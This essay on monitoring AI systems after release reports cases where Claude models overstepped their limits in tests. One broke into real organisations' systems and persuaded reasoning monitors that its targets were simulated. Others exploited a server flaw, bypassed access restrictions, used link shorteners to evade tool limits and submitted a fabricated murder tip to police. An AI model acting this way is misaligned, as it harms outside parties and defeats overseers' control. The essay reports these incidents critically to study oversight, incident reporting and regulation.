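The first explanation of an incident is often incomplete. In July 2026, when Anthropic first reported that Claude had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Somebody had left the tests connected to the internet by mistake, and Claude appeared to believe that its targets were simulated. For a second report in September, Anthropic restarted the model from several points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the targets were real did not meaningfully change what Claude Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.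 Anthropic now thinks that Claude interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and was reckless in pursuing its task.

Under the new explanation, the wrong setting was not the whole problem, so Anthropic added tests and training aimed at the model's behaviour, though it could not find a single root cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a program that monitors tests as they run. If a model tries aggressively to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access, the program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

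Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but a model reviewing transcripts from its own family may miss the same problems those models miss. New monitors that read a model's reasoning also missed the Mythos 5 incident when Anthropic tried them out, because they accepted the model's argument that nothing was real.

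### A false tip to the police

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) disclosed further cases involving real websites, some run by US federal, state and local agencies. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. This happened in tests and Anthropic's internal use, not in customers' conversations. Anthropic said the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact.

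According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), a news report, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip through a Philadelphia police form. In the tip, it claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

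The Philadelphia police system marked Claude's fake murder tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September. That was 72 days after Claude sent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) describes similar criticism.

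Anthropic had a record of the tip from the first night, but no person or program had recognised it as harmful. A short, polite message in a web form looks ordinary unless the reader asks whether it is true. The police had the message too, but could not have known that a machine wrote it.

Consulting stakeholders would have been difficult because the test chose pages at random, so Anthropic could not have known that it would involve the police. But almost anyone consulted could have warned that if a model fills in forms on strangers' websites, some of those forms will reach people who must take them seriously. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour.

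### Why incident counts mislead

Counts of AI incidents can rise because AI has become more dangerous, because more people use it, or because journalists pay it more attention. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* borrows a remedy from epidemiology, which is to estimate exposure (the number of opportunities for harm) separately from the harm itself. If questions about medicines quadruple while dangerous answers to them double, each question is half as likely to get a dangerous answer, even though more people get one.

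The method starts with a precise question. The pharmacy chain might ask, "Among customers who ask about a child's dose, how many get a dangerous answer each month?" Researchers then estimate exposure and harm in two periods and compare how fast each has grown. The trend is "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure are both growing, "mitigating" if only exposure is growing, "concentrating" if exposure is falling but harm per exposure is growing, and "receding" if both are falling. Researchers should decline to answer if the plausible range for an estimate spans more than a factor of 100.

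The paper applies this to conversations in which people in the United States sought a chatbot's support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It counts a response as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or behavior, or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
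| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The trend is therefore "mitigating", although the chatbots gave harmful responses in 1.6 million more conversations. Engineers need the share to tell whether the safeguards are improving, while a government needs the total to plan crisis services.

Incident databases would have given a very different impression. When the researchers searched the OECD's monitor and removed duplicates and general news stories, they were left with one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. Those cases involved deaths or injuries, which are much worse than a bad reply, but they are almost no help in estimating how often chatbots respond badly.

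The estimates in the table are rough. They apply OpenAI's figures to all chatbots, both the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (about 0.15%) and the rates at which its models responded badly. OpenAI measured the bad responses on particularly challenging conversations, so the estimates may overstate the harm. Allowing for errors of about a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, the paper gives "mitigating" a probability of 58.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. The remaining 31.6% is the chance that the trend is too unclear to classify.

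The method works badly for deliberate attacks, because attackers do not disclose how often they try and most failures go unreported. It also cannot reveal a new kind of harm, because someone has to define a harm before counting it.

Near misses could provide earlier warnings, and the false police tip was arguably a near miss. Sidhu and colleagues write that mature high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

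### Many complaints, one pattern

Fifty similar complaints about an AI system usually mean that something is wrong, even though any one of them may be a misunderstanding. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a method, which they first described in 2025, for finding such patterns. People who use or are affected by a particular AI system report bad experiences with it. An administrator combines the reports over time to learn how the system behaves, and acts if they reveal a problem. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system or an independent body.

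This form of participation does not require anyone to make forecasts. A parent only has to describe what happened, and can do so after every update, without knowing how the chatbot works or how it might change next month. This avoids Bratteteig and Verne's main objection, because people judge the system they are using.

Finding the pattern requires comparing a group's share of complaints with its share of users. Suppose 2% of the pharmacy chatbot's customers write in Polish, but they send 12 of its 60 complaints. They are then about 12 times as likely to complain as other customers. The chatbot may be worse in Polish, or Polish speakers may be more willing to report problems. If the chain is confident that they are at most three times as willing, they must be having problems at least four times as often. An earlier method by Dai and colleagues makes a similar assumption, limiting how much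 willingness to report can vary between groups. The chain could check its assumption by having a Polish-speaking pharmacist read a sample of answers.

Dai and colleagues contrast two American systems that collect reports from the public. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to respond. This may help the individual, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that came from analysing the complaints together, although academics have found worrying trends in them. The national system for reporting vaccine side effects is instead used to find patterns across reports. Doctors noticed that some people developed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after a COVID-19 vaccine. Later analysis of the reports suggested that the extra risk was limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues think that breaking the reports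 down by age and sex from the start would have shown this sooner.

Social media can partly serve the same purpose by accident. In April 2025, users posted many examples of GPT-4o's flattery, and likes and reposts showed how many people shared the complaint. But the examples were funny or shocking, and almost anyone could produce one. Reports of a fault that affects only people with a rare disease would probably not spread this way. Dai and colleagues point to Reddit threads from about the same time that described severe mental health crises that had developed over weeks of talking to ChatGPT. OpenAI did not respond to these threads as quickly and publicly as it did to the complaints about flattery.

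Complaints can also give people some power. Mozilla, a nonprofit, asked YouTube users to report videos they regretted watching. It found that a disproportionate share of these videos had come from YouTube's recommendations and that non-English speakers fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed anything as a result. FairFare, a project that collected drivers' pay data from ride-hailing apps, helped drivers organise and led to legislation.

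Who runs the reporting system therefore matters. A developer can fix the fault but may ignore the reports. An independent body has less information and cannot fix anything, but it can go to the press or to court. Either one will hear only from people who notice a harm, connect it with the AI system and know where to complain. Dai and colleagues know of no public reporting system for AI in mainstream use that meets their full definition, so the advantages of such systems for AI remain mostly untested.

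### Outsiders with inside access

People outside a company usually learn about its monitoring from what it publishes. In October 2026 METR published a review of the section on "misalignment in high-stakes settings" in Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

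The review is a good reason to give outsiders more access, because a careful reader of the public report would have formed too favourable a view. For its separate investigation of the four cybersecurity incidents, METR has an agreement with Anthropic that lets it read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks.

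In *send them in*, Leicht proposes keeping a few people from an independent organisation inside each AI company at all times to read its internal messages, examine its logs and ask to speak to executives. Leicht argues that many of the worst risks come from decisions about how to train a model, which a company may make long before release. Assessors who come to test the finished model would be too late to question those decisions.

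*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of outside scrutiny. The lowest is a time-limited audit, and the highest is continuous checking that would still work if the company tried to deceive the auditors. According to the paper, even the best current assessments lack features standard in established industries, such as independent auditors who draw extensively on private information.

Assessors stationed permanently inside an AI company might come to see things as its staff do, especially after years of working alongside them. They would also need protection if the company objected to their findings, because an assessor whose access depends on the company's goodwill has a reason to soften criticism. They still could not see what happens where a system is used, such as in a pharmacy, so their work would complement reports from the public.

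### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform after release. Providers must report serious incidents to the national authorities within 15 days, 10 days if somebody has died, or 2 days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. These duties will probably have little effect until December 2027, when the postponed rules for most high-risk systems begin to apply.

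The Act already requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, also calls for monitoring after release. But *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* notes that neither the Act nor the code specifies how to analyse the data. No one has to combine the incident reports or publish them, either.

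California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to a handful of developers of the most advanced models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues list what counts:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
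- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk.

The last of these can require a report before anyone is hurt, but the EU's definition mostly does not. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, uses California's definition. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the California law and the EU code.

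These laws would miss much of the harm described so far. If the pharmacy chatbot gave a fatal dose because of an ordinary mistake, the death would probably not count as a critical safety incident in California, since nobody lost control of the model. In the EU, the chain's chatbot is probably not a high-risk system. The model's developer might have to report the death if the model counts as a systemic risk, but could do so only if it learned of the death. The false police tip probably meets neither the EU nor the Californian definition, because it did no serious harm.

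### Private conversations and harms without records

Monitoring a pharmacy chatbot means storing and searching conversations about pregnancy, addiction and depression. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that companies get users' informed consent or remove identifying details, and process as little sensitive information as possible. They also cite research in which attackers recovered private information from supposedly anonymized data.

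Protecting customers' privacy can conflict with repairing harm to them. If the chain had deleted customers' names, it could have corrected the chatbot but not warned the 400 who got the wrong syrup dose. A reasonable compromise might be to store contact details separately for a few weeks and let staff use them only in an emergency. For less urgent purposes, a company can look at groups of conversations. Anthropic's Clio, as Dai and colleagues describe it, sorts chats into clusters and has Claude label each cluster, which can reveal uses that nobody expected.

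Some harms don't show up in logs. A person who downloads a model can run it where no company sees the conversations. A claimant refused a benefit may not know that AI was involved, and so has no reason to report it. People who slowly stop seeing friends because they prefer a chatbot may have thousands of pleasant conversations on record that show no sign of this.

Surveys can reach some of these people. In an October 2025 survey cited in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 said they used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support. Researchers could follow up by asking whether they see a doctor less often as a result. The paper recommends surveys and data from providers for harms that are too private or too widespread for individual incident reports. To detect the closure of a night desk, someone has to examine what the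 organisation did.

### Learning from harm already done

The main objection to monitoring is that it relies on evidence from people who have already been hurt and who did not agree to provide it. A company that expects to find faults after release may also put less effort into finding them before.

How well monitoring catches small harms before they grow depends on how quickly it detects them. A fault that produces ten wrong doses a day will cause about 40 if found in four days and 720 if found in 72. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, partly because so many people saw it. A rarer fault takes longer to detect and may do more damage to each person it affects.

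Monitoring also checks earlier forecasts, such as the Canadian immigration department's judgement that its software would have "little to no impact". A failure found this way can become a test for every later model, so the same failure is less likely to hurt more people.

This reply is convincing for harms that are frequent, limited and reversible. It fails for a catastrophe that happens only once. It is also weak for slow harms, to which Collingridge's dilemma applies fully, because they may be hard to undo by the time anyone can measure them.

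Monitoring can sometimes find warning signs before harm occurs, such as near misses, rising numbers of calls to pharmacists, or attempts at a forbidden action. Anthropic's program for blocking escapes from tests looks for such attempts. Somebody has to decide in advance which attempts to block, and it is easy to leave one out, as Claude's instructions in the Philadelphia test did.
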